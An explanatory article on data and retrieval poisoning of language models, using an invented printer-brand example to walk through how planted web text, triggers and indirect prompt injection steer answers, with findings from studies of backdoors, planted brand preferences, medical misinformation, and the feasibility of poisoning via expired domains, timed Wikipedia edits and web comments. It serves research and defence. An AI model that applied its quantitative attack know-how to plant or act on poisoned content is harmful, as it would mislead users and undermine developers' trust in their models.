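# Data and retrieval poisoning: steering language models toward attacker-chosen names and answers

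## How outside text reaches a model's answers

Data poisoning and retrieval poisoning steer a language model by planting text in the material it is trained on or the material it looks up. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and most other chatbots, write by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time. They learn from enormous collections of text copied mostly from the web, and many chatbots also search the web before they answer. Strangers wrote nearly all of that material. Anyone with something to sell or a story to spread therefore has a reason to add to it, hoping that a chatbot will later recommend a certain brand, praise a certain person or repeat a certain false claim.

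Website owners have spent decades trying to trick search engines into ranking their pages higher. By 2006, computer scientists were publishing methods for detecting spam pages from their content, and *Scoring Without the Engine* (2026), a paper on grading web content for AI search, still cites that work. Data poisoning came out of machine-learning research. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) date the first poisoning of a deep neural network to a 2017 experiment in which researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in training images so that the trained classifier would misclassify them. Poisoning also works on text classifiers. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) added 50 examples to the training set of a program that labels text as positive or negative,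 which then often labeled text containing "James Bond" as positive. None of the 50 examples mentioned James Bond, so searching the training set for the name would not have found them.

### From web text to a printer recommendation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which printer is more reliable, an Ostrel or a Pennick. Both brands are invented, and the attacker in this example works for Pennick.

The model reads the question as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a raw score, the logit, for how well that token would continue the text. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

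P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the reply so far is "the more reliable printer is the", the next token determines which printer it names. If the logit is 2.0 for Ostrel and 1.0 for Pennick, and every other token has negligible probability, the model writes Ostrel 73% of the time. If Pennick's logit is raised by 2, the model writes Pennick 73% of the time instead. Every attack in this literature is an attempt to change the gap between logits like these.

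The logits depend on the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers set during training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of mostly web text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This procedure does not distinguish what is true from what people often write. If the web contains many sentences about Pennick printers outlasting Ostrels, the adjustments raise Pennick's logit in similar contexts. *Layer of Truth* (2025), which continued the pretraining of existing models on falsified text, found that probability shifted from the correct answer to the false one in abrupt steps.

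In post-training, the developer turns the text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on ratings of its replies. This data is much harder for an outsider to tamper with. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that companies often verify and curate it by hand, whereas pretraining sets are too big for anyone to check.

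Retrieval adds a step when a user asks a question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever converts the question and every stored document into lists of numbers that roughly capture meaning, scores each document by how close its numbers are to the question's, and passes the closest few to the model. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard design. The model then writes its answer with those documents in its input next to the question. When the collection is the open web, a search engine handles much of the early processing. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the system crawls and indexes pages in advance, finds candidates for a query, re-orders them with finer measures of relevance, and gives the top few to the model. Retrieval changes only the model's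 input, not its parameters, but a sentence about Pennick's reliability a few hundred tokens back can still shift the logits a long way.

### Three points of entry

The Pennick employee can try to get text into the training data. This requires only the ability to publish where crawlers copy text, such as on a website, in a Wikipedia edit or in comments under other people's articles. The employee can't make the crawler visit or make the developer's filters keep the text. If the text does get through, it affects everyone who uses the model until the developer retrains it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that undoing the damage may mean training a new model from scratch. People who supply post-training examples or ratings have a more direct route, but there are far fewer of them.

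The documents that a chatbot fetches are a quicker target. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) sorts web pages by who can write on them: editorial pages require institutional authority, commercial pages admit only sellers filling in a fixed product form, and user-generated pages, such as forums and question-and-answer sites, take free text from any account holder. An employee of a printer company can write on the last two kinds without hacking a site. *GEO-Bench* (2026) observes that in shopping, the product descriptions that models rank come from the parties who gain from a high rank. Writing web content so that AI search tools will cite or recommend it is known in the trade as generative engine optimisation (GEO), and much of it is ordinary marketing. New text can affect answers once the search tool picks it up, and it stops doing so when somebody removes the page or the page drops down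 the rankings. Until then, one planted page can reach many users, and *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that such content persists across queries and sessions.

Finally, an attacker can manipulate individual tokens. On the input side, they can choose the exact sequence of tokens, readable or not, that raises the target's logit most. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites work in which carefully chosen text sequences biased product recommenders toward a target. On the output side, whoever runs the model, or the software around it, can add a number to Pennick's logit directly, forbid the token "Ostrel", or swap the names after the model has finished. Outsiders rarely have that access, but app developers, hosting companies and the makers of a malicious browser extension might. The effect lasts for one reply, so the attacker has to intervene in every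 reply. A token sequence that a seller pastes into a product page is a mixed case, because it works on the model token by token but arrives and persists like any other fetched document.

### Triggers, claims and instructions

Attackers can plant text to affect every user or only some. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, whereas belief manipulation needs no trigger. Zhang and colleagues trained models with both. In one of their backdoor attacks, the model produced gibberish whenever a chosen string appeared in the prompt, and its output was otherwise indistinguishable from a clean model's. Their belief manipulation aimed to make models favour one product over another for anyone who asked, and they used HP and Epson printers as an example.

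For Pennick, a backdoor with an odd trigger string is close to useless, because customers won't type it. The line between a backdoor and a manipulated belief blurs when the trigger is an ordinary phrase, such as "James Bond" in the classifier experiment. A trigger like "home office" would catch plenty of real shoppers. A tester who doesn't know the trigger may never see a backdoor. Everyone who asks the relevant question can see a manipulated belief, but it is hard to distinguish from a preference the model learned from text nobody planted.

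The planted text may also be a claim or a command. A forum post saying that Pennick printers hardly ever jam is a claim, which may be slanted or false, and the model weighs it along with whatever else the retriever fetched. Indirect prompt injection hides a command to the model in the content, telling it to recommend Pennick. It works because a model receives its instructions and the retrieved text as one stream of tokens. Developers can try to teach a model to ignore commands in documents, but they can't teach it to ignore claims in them, since the purpose of retrieval is to use those claims. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (Kriplani, 2026) makes this point about plain brand mentions, which contain no instruction for an injection defence to catch.

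### The two conditions

Whatever the route, the text has to get in and the model has to act on it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. As a formula:

P(steered) = P(reached) × P(adopted, given reached)

Suppose the model names Pennick in 90% of the cases where the planted page is in its input, but the page gets there for only 1% of the relevant questions. The model then gives the planted answer to 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009, or 0.9%, of those questions. A laboratory test that puts the page straight into the model's input would correctly measure a rate of 90%, a hundred times higher.

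The formula assumes that the model never names the target without the planted text. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) uses the same equation for AI agents that write research reports. The assumption held there because the promoted entities were fictitious. But a model may well recommend a real printer without the planted text, and those recommendations need subtracting.

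The chance that outside text reaches a model is often the product of several smaller chances. For comments posted under web articles, Graf and colleagues multiplied the chances that a page takes comments, that the comment survives conversion to plain text and that the page passes the developer's filters, and got about 0.13%. An attacker can make up for low odds by planting more text. If 100 planted pages each had an independent 1% chance of reaching the model, at least one would arrive with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real pages on the same subject rise and fall together in the rankings, so the true figure would probably be lower. In training, the factors are harder to separate, because whether the model adopts the planted content depends on how many copies got in. In earlier work that Graf and colleagues build on, 250 documents were enough for a backdoor.

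Making a planted document easier to retrieve can make it less effective at changing the answer, and vice versa. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *ToxicRAG* that a single document must match the question closely enough for the retriever to pick it, argue strongly enough to change the answer, and still look like ordinary content. According to *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, researchers have observed that the search stage of AI search engines filters out classic spam, while manipulation aimed at the model that writes the answer still works.

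### Measures of success

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model produces the output the attacker wanted. Fendley and colleagues define it as the average of a success function over the test set. The attacker, or in practice the researcher, supplies that function, so the rate depends on what they count as success. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, an attack succeeds when the system recommends a fake brand, while in *PoisonedRAG* it succeeds when the system gives a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on testing attacks that bypass safety rules, argues that such rates are comparable only if the underlying quantities are meaningful to compare and each rate accurately measures the quantity it is meant to. Many comparisons between poisoning studies would not meet both conditions.

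Studies of belief manipulation usually report a change in preference against a clean model. If an unpoisoned model favours the target brand, Pennick, in 48 of 100 wordings of a question and the poisoned model favours it in 60, the effect is 12 percentage points. Zhang, Rando and colleagues determine which brand a model favours by checking whether it gives a higher probability to a sentence preferring the target than to one preferring the alternative. This method is precise and takes little compute, but it can exaggerate the effect. If poisoning moves a model from 49% to 51% for Pennick on some wording, the method counts a complete change of preference, although a user reading the model's replies would hardly notice.

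Retrieval studies can measure the stages separately. The retrieval hit rate is the share of questions for which the planted passage is among the top few fetched. The mention rate is the share of answers that name the target. Kriplani's experiment shows how much the two rates differ for a single attack. Software rewrote one sentence in each of 1,000 web articles to include an invented brand, without praise or advertising, and a retriever passed ten passages per question to several models. The table compares the condition most favourable to the attacker (a question close to the article's topic, a brand from the same field, GPT-5-mini writing the answer) with a much less favourable one (a broad question, a brand from another field, the small model Llama-3.1-8B).

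| Measure | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval hit rate | 82.2% | 45.3% |
| Mention rate when the passage was fetched | 75.9% | 40.1% |
| Mention rate over all questions | 62.7% | 18.2% |
| Recommendation rate over all questions | 45.3% | 7.5% |

The two-condition formula fits well, giving 62.4% (0.822 × 0.759) against a measured 62.7%. A report could truthfully give the success rate in the favourable condition as either 82% or 45%. Even 45% is generous, because the recommendation rate counts any answer that presents the brand as an option to consider, and the experiment assumed that the altered article was already in the searchable collection.

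A model that fails to give the right answer also doesn't necessarily give the planted one. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) altered passages after retrieval, so the altered text was certain to reach the model. With three passages altered, the "fooled" rate was 72.0% among questions the model had answered correctly from clean text, but "adoption" of the planted answer was only 15.2%. Adoption was higher, at 23.5%, with two passages altered, though the three-passage figures rest on 105 cases, so the difference may be noise. The model declined to answer in 31.3% of cases with no altered passages and 62.9% with three, which suggests that the tampering more often stopped the model from answering than made it give the planted answer. A refusal would not help Pennick sell printers, but either outcome would serve an attacker who only wanted to stop the model from recommending Ostrel.

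## Experiments that train models from scratch on poisoned text

Outsiders cannot experiment on a large AI company's training run, so researchers who study poisoning build small models of their own. They choose the clean text, mix in a known amount of poison and train from random parameters. Their experiments measure whether the model acts on the poisoned text, and whether it still does so after post-training has turned it into an assistant. They don't test whether planted text would get past crawlers and filters, because the researchers insert the poison themselves.

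These models are small because pretraining is expensive. The largest has 13 billion parameters, and many have fewer than one billion. Several experiments use about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal because it makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Commercial chatbots are much larger and train on trillions of tokens, so applying the results to them requires a lot of extrapolation.

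### Planted preferences

Zhang and colleagues were the first to poison pretraining data and track the effect through to a finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then post-trained each model on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example replies, and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two replies.

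For the belief-manipulation attack, the researchers used 50 pairs of competing products, such as Netflix and Amazon Prime Video, and 50 factual comparisons. They chose the favoured product at random but always favoured the wrong answer in the factual comparisons, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each pair, with a reply favouring each side. For each pair, the researchers put 40 questions into the training data with the attacker's preferred reply and kept the other ten for testing. The poisoned text consisted of chats between a user and an assistant in the formats of five existing models. None of these matched the format used in later post-training, which an outside attacker would not know.

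After post-training, the poisoned models gave the target sentence the higher probability more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The paper describes "a consistent bias" toward the target but shows its size only in charts, and it reports no clear relation to model size. Zhang and colleagues tested this attack only at a poison rate of 0.1%. The 0.001% in their abstract comes from a different attack, in which a trigger made the model write gibberish, so it does not show how little poisoned text this attack would need.

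Graf and colleagues ran a similar brand experiment in 2026 and published the numbers. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using about 40 tokens per parameter, and poisoned each model on one of three brand pairs from the earlier study: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They wrote 60 questions and answers per pair by hand, put 40 into the training data and tested on the other 20. The score is the share of test questions on which the model favours the attacker's brand, judged by likelihood as in the earlier study. The table shows how much that score rose over a clean model of the same size, at a poison rate of 0.1%.

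| Parameters | Rise before SFT (points) | Rise after SFT (points) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before fine-tuning, the poisoned 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the attacker's brand 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. With a hundredth as much poison (0.001%), the gap after fine-tuning was still 2.3 points. The test used only 60 questions across the three brand pairs, so a gap of two or three points could be chance. But after fine-tuning, the poisoned models favoured the attacker's brand more than the clean models did at all fifteen combinations of model size and poison rate, which suggests that a faint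 preference survived.

The figures above come from poisoned text with "User" and "Assistant" labels, which a filter could easily catch. Graf and colleagues also tried question-and-answer labels, and unlabelled text that would pass more easily for an ordinary web comment. All three versions moved the models by 17 to 21 points before fine-tuning. At 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuning reduced the effect to 2.2 points for the question-and-answer version and eliminated it for the unlabelled version (−0.3).

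The two studies' results differ less than they appear to. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training, so a rise of 2.6 points might qualify. They may still have found a larger effect, which several differences in design could explain.

Too little poison does not explain the difference between the two studies. The 100 pairs in the earlier study appear to have shared 100 million tokens, or about a million per pair, while the largest model in the later study trained on about 52 million tokens of poison about one pair. But those 52 million tokens came from 40 short texts of perhaps 60 tokens each, so each text must have been repeated some 20,000 times. Zhang and colleagues spread their poison over 4,000 dialogues and five layouts. A model trained on a preference in many layouts may apply it to an unfamiliar layout more readily than a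 model that has memorised a few passages.

The post-training data also differed. Zhang and colleagues used two older public collections, OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF, while Graf and colleagues used parts of a newer one, Dolci, and skipped DPO. Perhaps the newer data overwrites more of the planted preference, but neither team tested this by training its own poisoned models on the other's data. Three brand pairs are also a small sample, because some brands may be much easier to promote than others. The later study is the better guide to how much preference remains, since it reports the amounts. The earlier one is still the only test of planted brand preferences in models above 1.3 billion parameters.

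### A fixed number of documents

Zhang and colleagues described their poison as a share of the training data. If attacks required a fixed share, an attacker would need more poisoned text for larger models, which need more training data. At 0.1%, poisoning a trillion-token dataset would take a billion tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on this share or on the number of poisoned samples.

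The study trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each of these eight set-ups was run three times with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, which made 72 models in total. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The planted behaviour was therefore gibberish after the trigger, and none of the models was trained to favour a name or give a particular answer.

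To detect gibberish, the researchers measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant the text was visibly broken. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share more than 20 times smaller, yet the results were much the same. *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, a summary by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that took part in the study, concludes that poisoning may be more feasible than people had believed.

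Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They took a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and continued its training on text that included examples of this switch, varying the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on how much clean text came between them.

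The pattern also held in fine-tuning, though an attacker there needs access to data that few outsiders can touch. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger would make it comply with requests it normally refuses, and varied the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000. A formula that fits the results is

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. By this formula a 70% success rate takes about 23 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 27 among 100,000. A hundred times more clean data buys the defender four examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact constants mean little. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service: 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make it switch to German more than 80%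 of the time, at all three dataset sizes.

Training on clean data after the poison can weaken a backdoor. In the Pythia runs, at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text gradually lowered the success rate from nearly 100%, and the speed of the decline depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the later clean examples eventually brought the success rate close to zero. Training that directly targeted the planted behaviour worked fastest. After about 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo switched language less than 30% of the time, and similar training nearly eliminated the behaviour in Pythia. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 gibberish models through realistic post-training, so the figure of 250 documents comes from models that had not yet been trained as assistants.

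### A rule that survived post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tracked a triggered behaviour from pretraining through post-training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then post-trained them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. Post-training had three clean stages: SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens and linked a cue to an action the attacker chose. In the main version, the cue was a kind of ordinary text that a user's own request might well contain.

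The team wrote the poison in two forms. The first was sample dialogues, much like Zhang and colleagues' chats, in which the user's message contained the cue and the assistant responded with the action. The second was prose documents resembling forum answers, manual pages or lists of software changes, each of which stated the rule as if it were an established fact. The table gives the results after all three stages of post-training, averaged over three training runs.

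| Parameters | Prose: success at least once in 32 tries | Prose: success per try | Dialogues: success at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 0.3% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 3.2% |

Counting a request as successful if at least one of 32 tries works suits an attacker who needs to break into a computer only once. For someone selling printers, the rate per try is the relevant measure, because it reflects how often an ordinary customer hears the brand name. The two columns also show that the behaviour was uneven. If every try at 1.7 billion parameters had an independent 10.9% chance of producing the action, about 97% of requests would have produced it at least once in 32 tries. Only 52% did, so the successes must have clustered on certain requests and in certain training runs.

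Across three runs that differed only in their random seed, the success rate within 32 tries ranged from under 1% to 31% at 0.6 billion parameters, from 24% to 84% at 1.7 billion, and from 88% to 97% at 4 billion. The upward trend with size is therefore clearer than any single figure for the two smaller models. Success also rose with size when the cue was an artificial one that the attacker would have to plant in front of the agent, but it was much lower, at 10.5% within 32 tries and 1.8% per try for the largest model.

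Without the cue, the post-trained models took the action in at most 0.06% of samples, and models trained without poison never did. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, so a developer would not have detected the poisoning from the usual benchmarks.

### Poison count and poison rate

The 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues were not enough for Hu and colleagues, whose extra runs with 250 prose documents produced no successes at any of the three model sizes. With 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter model had a success rate of only 1.4% in 32 tries. Even with the count fixed at 50,000, the artificial cue worked on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of requests in the small, medium and large models. Each of these three figures comes from one run on a corpus matched to the model's size, and given how much the repeated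 runs differed, the medium model's higher rate may be due to chance.

The results conflict partly because the studies count documents, which differ in length. A poisoned document in the gibberish study averaged 1,680 tokens, while the prose documents averaged about 200, so 250 of them amounted to 420,000 tokens in one study and 50,000 in the other. The tasks also differed in difficulty. A model can produce gibberish in countless ways, but it has to reproduce a particular command almost exactly, and Hu and colleagues required it to do so after three stages of clean training. The figure of 250 comes from a test of one easy behaviour at an earlier stage of training.

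The more general claim, that the absolute quantity of poison matters more than its share of the training text, has better support, including figures from Graf and colleagues on brand preferences. Their models trained on different amounts of text, so the same poisoning rate meant different quantities of poison. The 65-million-parameter model at a rate of 0.1% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.01% both saw between 2.5 and 3 million poisoned tokens, and their preferences before fine-tuning rose by 18.6 and 17.6 points. With less poison, about 260,000 to 280,000 tokens, the rises were 9.5 and 11.1 points. In each comparison the larger model saw eleven times as much clean text, but this dilution made little difference. The larger model may also learn more from each example, which would offset some of the dilution, and these runs cannot separate the two effects. The rise levelled off at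 around 20 points even when the researchers added more poison.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, did find a law in terms of the poison rate, but for a different outcome. They corrupted larger shares of the training data at random and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

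Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poison rate and C and a are constants fitted to the data. The exponent a increased with model size and drifted as training went on. In a simple smooth model of training, a would be exactly 2, so that halving the poison would quarter the damage. Much of the paper explains why real runs give an exponent that isn't a whole number.

The two findings are compatible. Billions of clean tokens also train the predictions that general language ability depends on, so the share of clean data matters. If a trigger appears in no clean document, the model learns what follows it only from the few hundred poisoned examples. A brand preference falls somewhere in between, since the web already contains plenty of text about Boeing and Airbus.

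### Why a triggered action lasted and a preference faded

In larger models, the action that Hu and colleagues planted was more reliable after post-training, while the preference that Graf and colleagues planted nearly disappeared. No experiment has tested both under the same conditions, so any explanation for the difference has to come from comparing the designs of the two studies.

Some of the contrast comes from how the teams tested their models. Graf and colleagues tested each untuned model in the same layout as its poison, which is the most favourable condition, and then tested the fine-tuned model in an unfamiliar chat format. The drop from 19.0 to 2.6 points therefore combines the effects of further training and a new layout. Hu and colleagues instead tested their untuned agents in an unfavourable condition, a chat format that the agents had not yet learned. The largest agent took the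 planted action in 30% of cases, which rose to 92% once fine-tuning had taught it the format. A test of Graf and colleagues' fine-tuned models in the original layout would show how much of the preference was gone.

The form of the poison matters at least as much. Graf and colleagues used only questions followed by answers, even in the unlabelled version. When Hu and colleagues used dialogues, their attack nearly vanished too. At 4 billion parameters, it succeeded on 3.2% of requests, compared with 92.7% for prose. They propose that a model learns a pattern of response from dialogues, which later training on clean dialogues overwrites, but learns something closer to a fact from prose, which it can use in any format. If they are right, the brand experiments used the weaker kind of poison. An attacker working for Pennick would more naturally write reviews and articles than dialogues, but none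 of these from-scratch experiments has tested whether brand claims in prose survive clean post-training.

Post-training also opposes some planted behaviours more directly than others. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived, and their post-training data contained nothing about what to do after the trigger. Their backdoor for bypassing safety rules did not measurably survive, and the safety examples trained the model to do the opposite. The German-switching results fit this pattern, since examples that directly contradicted the behaviour removed it quickly. A brand preference is more exposed than a rare trigger because it affects the kind of ordinary questions that post-training covers. But a general chat collection probably contains few comparisons of Citroen and Renault, so any opposition would have to be indirect, such as from examples that teach a model to weigh two options evenly.

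Larger models could then be more or less vulnerable, because they learn rare associations better but also learn more from a given set of fine-tuning examples. The attack would strengthen with scale where fine-tuning leaves the planted behaviour alone, and could weaken where fine-tuning trains against it. This conjecture would fit both sets of results, but one finding seems to conflict with it. In *Layer of Truth*, common and concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. If competition from clean text protected a belief, common facts should have been the hardest to move.

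The model sizes also overlap only slightly. Graf and colleagues stopped at 1.3 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues' smallest model, with 0.6 billion, gave erratic results. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase with model size for only one of their four attacks, a trigger that made the model repeat its private instructions. A preference that fades as models grow from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters might keep fading in larger models, or it might return in models large enough to treat the poison as information about the world.

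### What the models write

The likelihood scores in both brand experiments do not show whether a model would ever write either sentence being compared. Suppose a model gives "Pennick makes more reliable printers than Ostrel" a probability of one in a million, and the reverse claim a probability of one in two million. The test would count this as a preference for Pennick, but a customer who asked the question would almost always get some other answer, perhaps that both brands have good and bad models. Post-training often teaches assistants to answer this way, so a likelihood score could rise without the model recommending the brand more often. Graf and colleagues' 71.5% is therefore not the share of users who would have heard the attacker's brand.

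Zhang and colleagues printed a few freely written replies. In one, their largest model, after full post-training, told a user that Texas was slightly smaller than California and invented an area for each. This shows that a planted falsehood can reach a written answer, but one example doesn't show how often that happens. *Layer of Truth* also found that the form of the question matters. After poisoning, a model that had correctly answered "puck" gave the planted answer "ball" to a direct question and to a true-or-false version. When asked for a yes or no, or for a reply in a structured data format, the model often ignored the instructions and produced something malformed, a failure that a likelihood test would miss.

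In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.3 and 4 billion parameters on The Pile, a public collection of text, after replacing a small part of it with fake medical articles. They then had people read what the models wrote. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated the 50,000 fake articles for less than $100. The articles had no trigger and were written in the style of research papers, so they resemble what a propagandist or a marketer might publish more closely than the brand dialogues do.

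Alber and colleagues gave the models short openings, such as the name of a medical condition followed by "treatment", and let them continue. They then reviewed hundreds of the passages by hand for harmful claims. In the smallest attack, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. If that is a relative increase, a model that had written something harmful in 20 of every 100 passages would now do so in about 21. The effect is small for any one reader, though it could add up across a widely used system. The models had not been trained as assistants, so the experiment does not test whether the misinformation would survive that training.

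The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard language and medical tests, so Alber and colleagues proposed checking the models' output instead. In their method, GPT-4 extracts each medical claim from a reply as a triple made up of a first concept, a relation and a second concept, such as "aspirin, treats, headache". A program then looks for the nearest match in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 such triples from the medical literature, and flags the reply if any claim has no match. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, reports that the check caught 91.9% of harmful passages and that 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful.

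The check is only as good as the database it uses as a reference. When the researchers substituted UMLS, another large medical database, they found only about 11% of the true and harmless relationships they looked up, so the method would have flagged nearly everything. Medicine at least has settled claims from which to build such a database, but there is usually no agreed reference for a claim that one printer is more reliable than another.

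## Measurements of how much planted text reaches training data

Researchers who train their own models add the poison by hand, but an outsider has to get it past the crawler that copies web pages, the program that extracts their plain text, and the filters that discard most of them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observed that a vast literature assumed the attacker could already alter the training set, and they examined whether anyone could.

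### Expired domains and timed edits

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" describes two ways to plant content in training data. The first exploits datasets that list web addresses instead of storing copies. Many collections of captioned images do this because storing billions of pictures is expensive and raises copyright problems. Each user of the dataset has to download the pictures from the original sites. Some site owners stop paying for their domain names, and anyone who buys a lapsed name can choose what later users download from it. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M.

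Carlini and colleagues bought some lapsed domains to find out whether people still downloaded these datasets. They served no images from the domains and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images for each target (0.00025% of the total), and the model misclassified the target image as planned in 60% of cases. They looked for signs that somebody had already tried this on the real datasets and found none.

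The other way matters more for language models. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site, so developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which it publishes twice a month. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do so keeps the vandalism for good. The snapshot process went through articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given one. If the attacker edits each article at an offset a from the predicted time, the share of edits that end up in the snapshot is at least

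A(a) = average over articles of [1 − P(reverted before the snapshot)] × [1 if the edit came in time, otherwise 0]

An attacker has to edit an article before the snapshot copies it, but late enough that editors are unlikely to revert the change first. With the best timing, the formula gives 6.5% for English Wikipedia. For other languages it gives 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. These figures tend to be higher partly because a smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy and its schedule is easier to predict.

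The team worked from 18 months of public edit records and made no edits itself. Their estimate ignores account bans and limits on editing speed, which would lower it, and repeated attempts on the same article, which would raise it. At a 6.5% success rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles in one snapshot would have to make about 3,850 edits (250 / 0.065) within roughly a day, which Wikipedia's editors would probably notice. Wikipedia also makes up less of the training text than it used to. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model, but Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset.

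The makers of six of the image datasets have fixed part of the problem by publishing a cryptographic hash for every picture, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes at all. Carlini and colleagues added an option to the most popular download tool to check these hashes. But the check also rejects images that have changed harmlessly, since many sites resize or re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original files. LAION-400M's makers therefore left the check optional, and three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

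Carlini and colleagues suggested copying Wikipedia articles into each snapshot in random order, or holding the snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. They estimate that the delay would cut the vandalism in a snapshot by a factor of five. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

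### The odds for a planted comment

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from millions of unrelated sites. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment planted on such a page would end up in training data.

They sampled 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of these pages, they replaced real comments with their own questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the text extraction and filtering software that produced Dolma 3.

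| Stage | Share passing | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three filters together pass 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 is about 0.0013.

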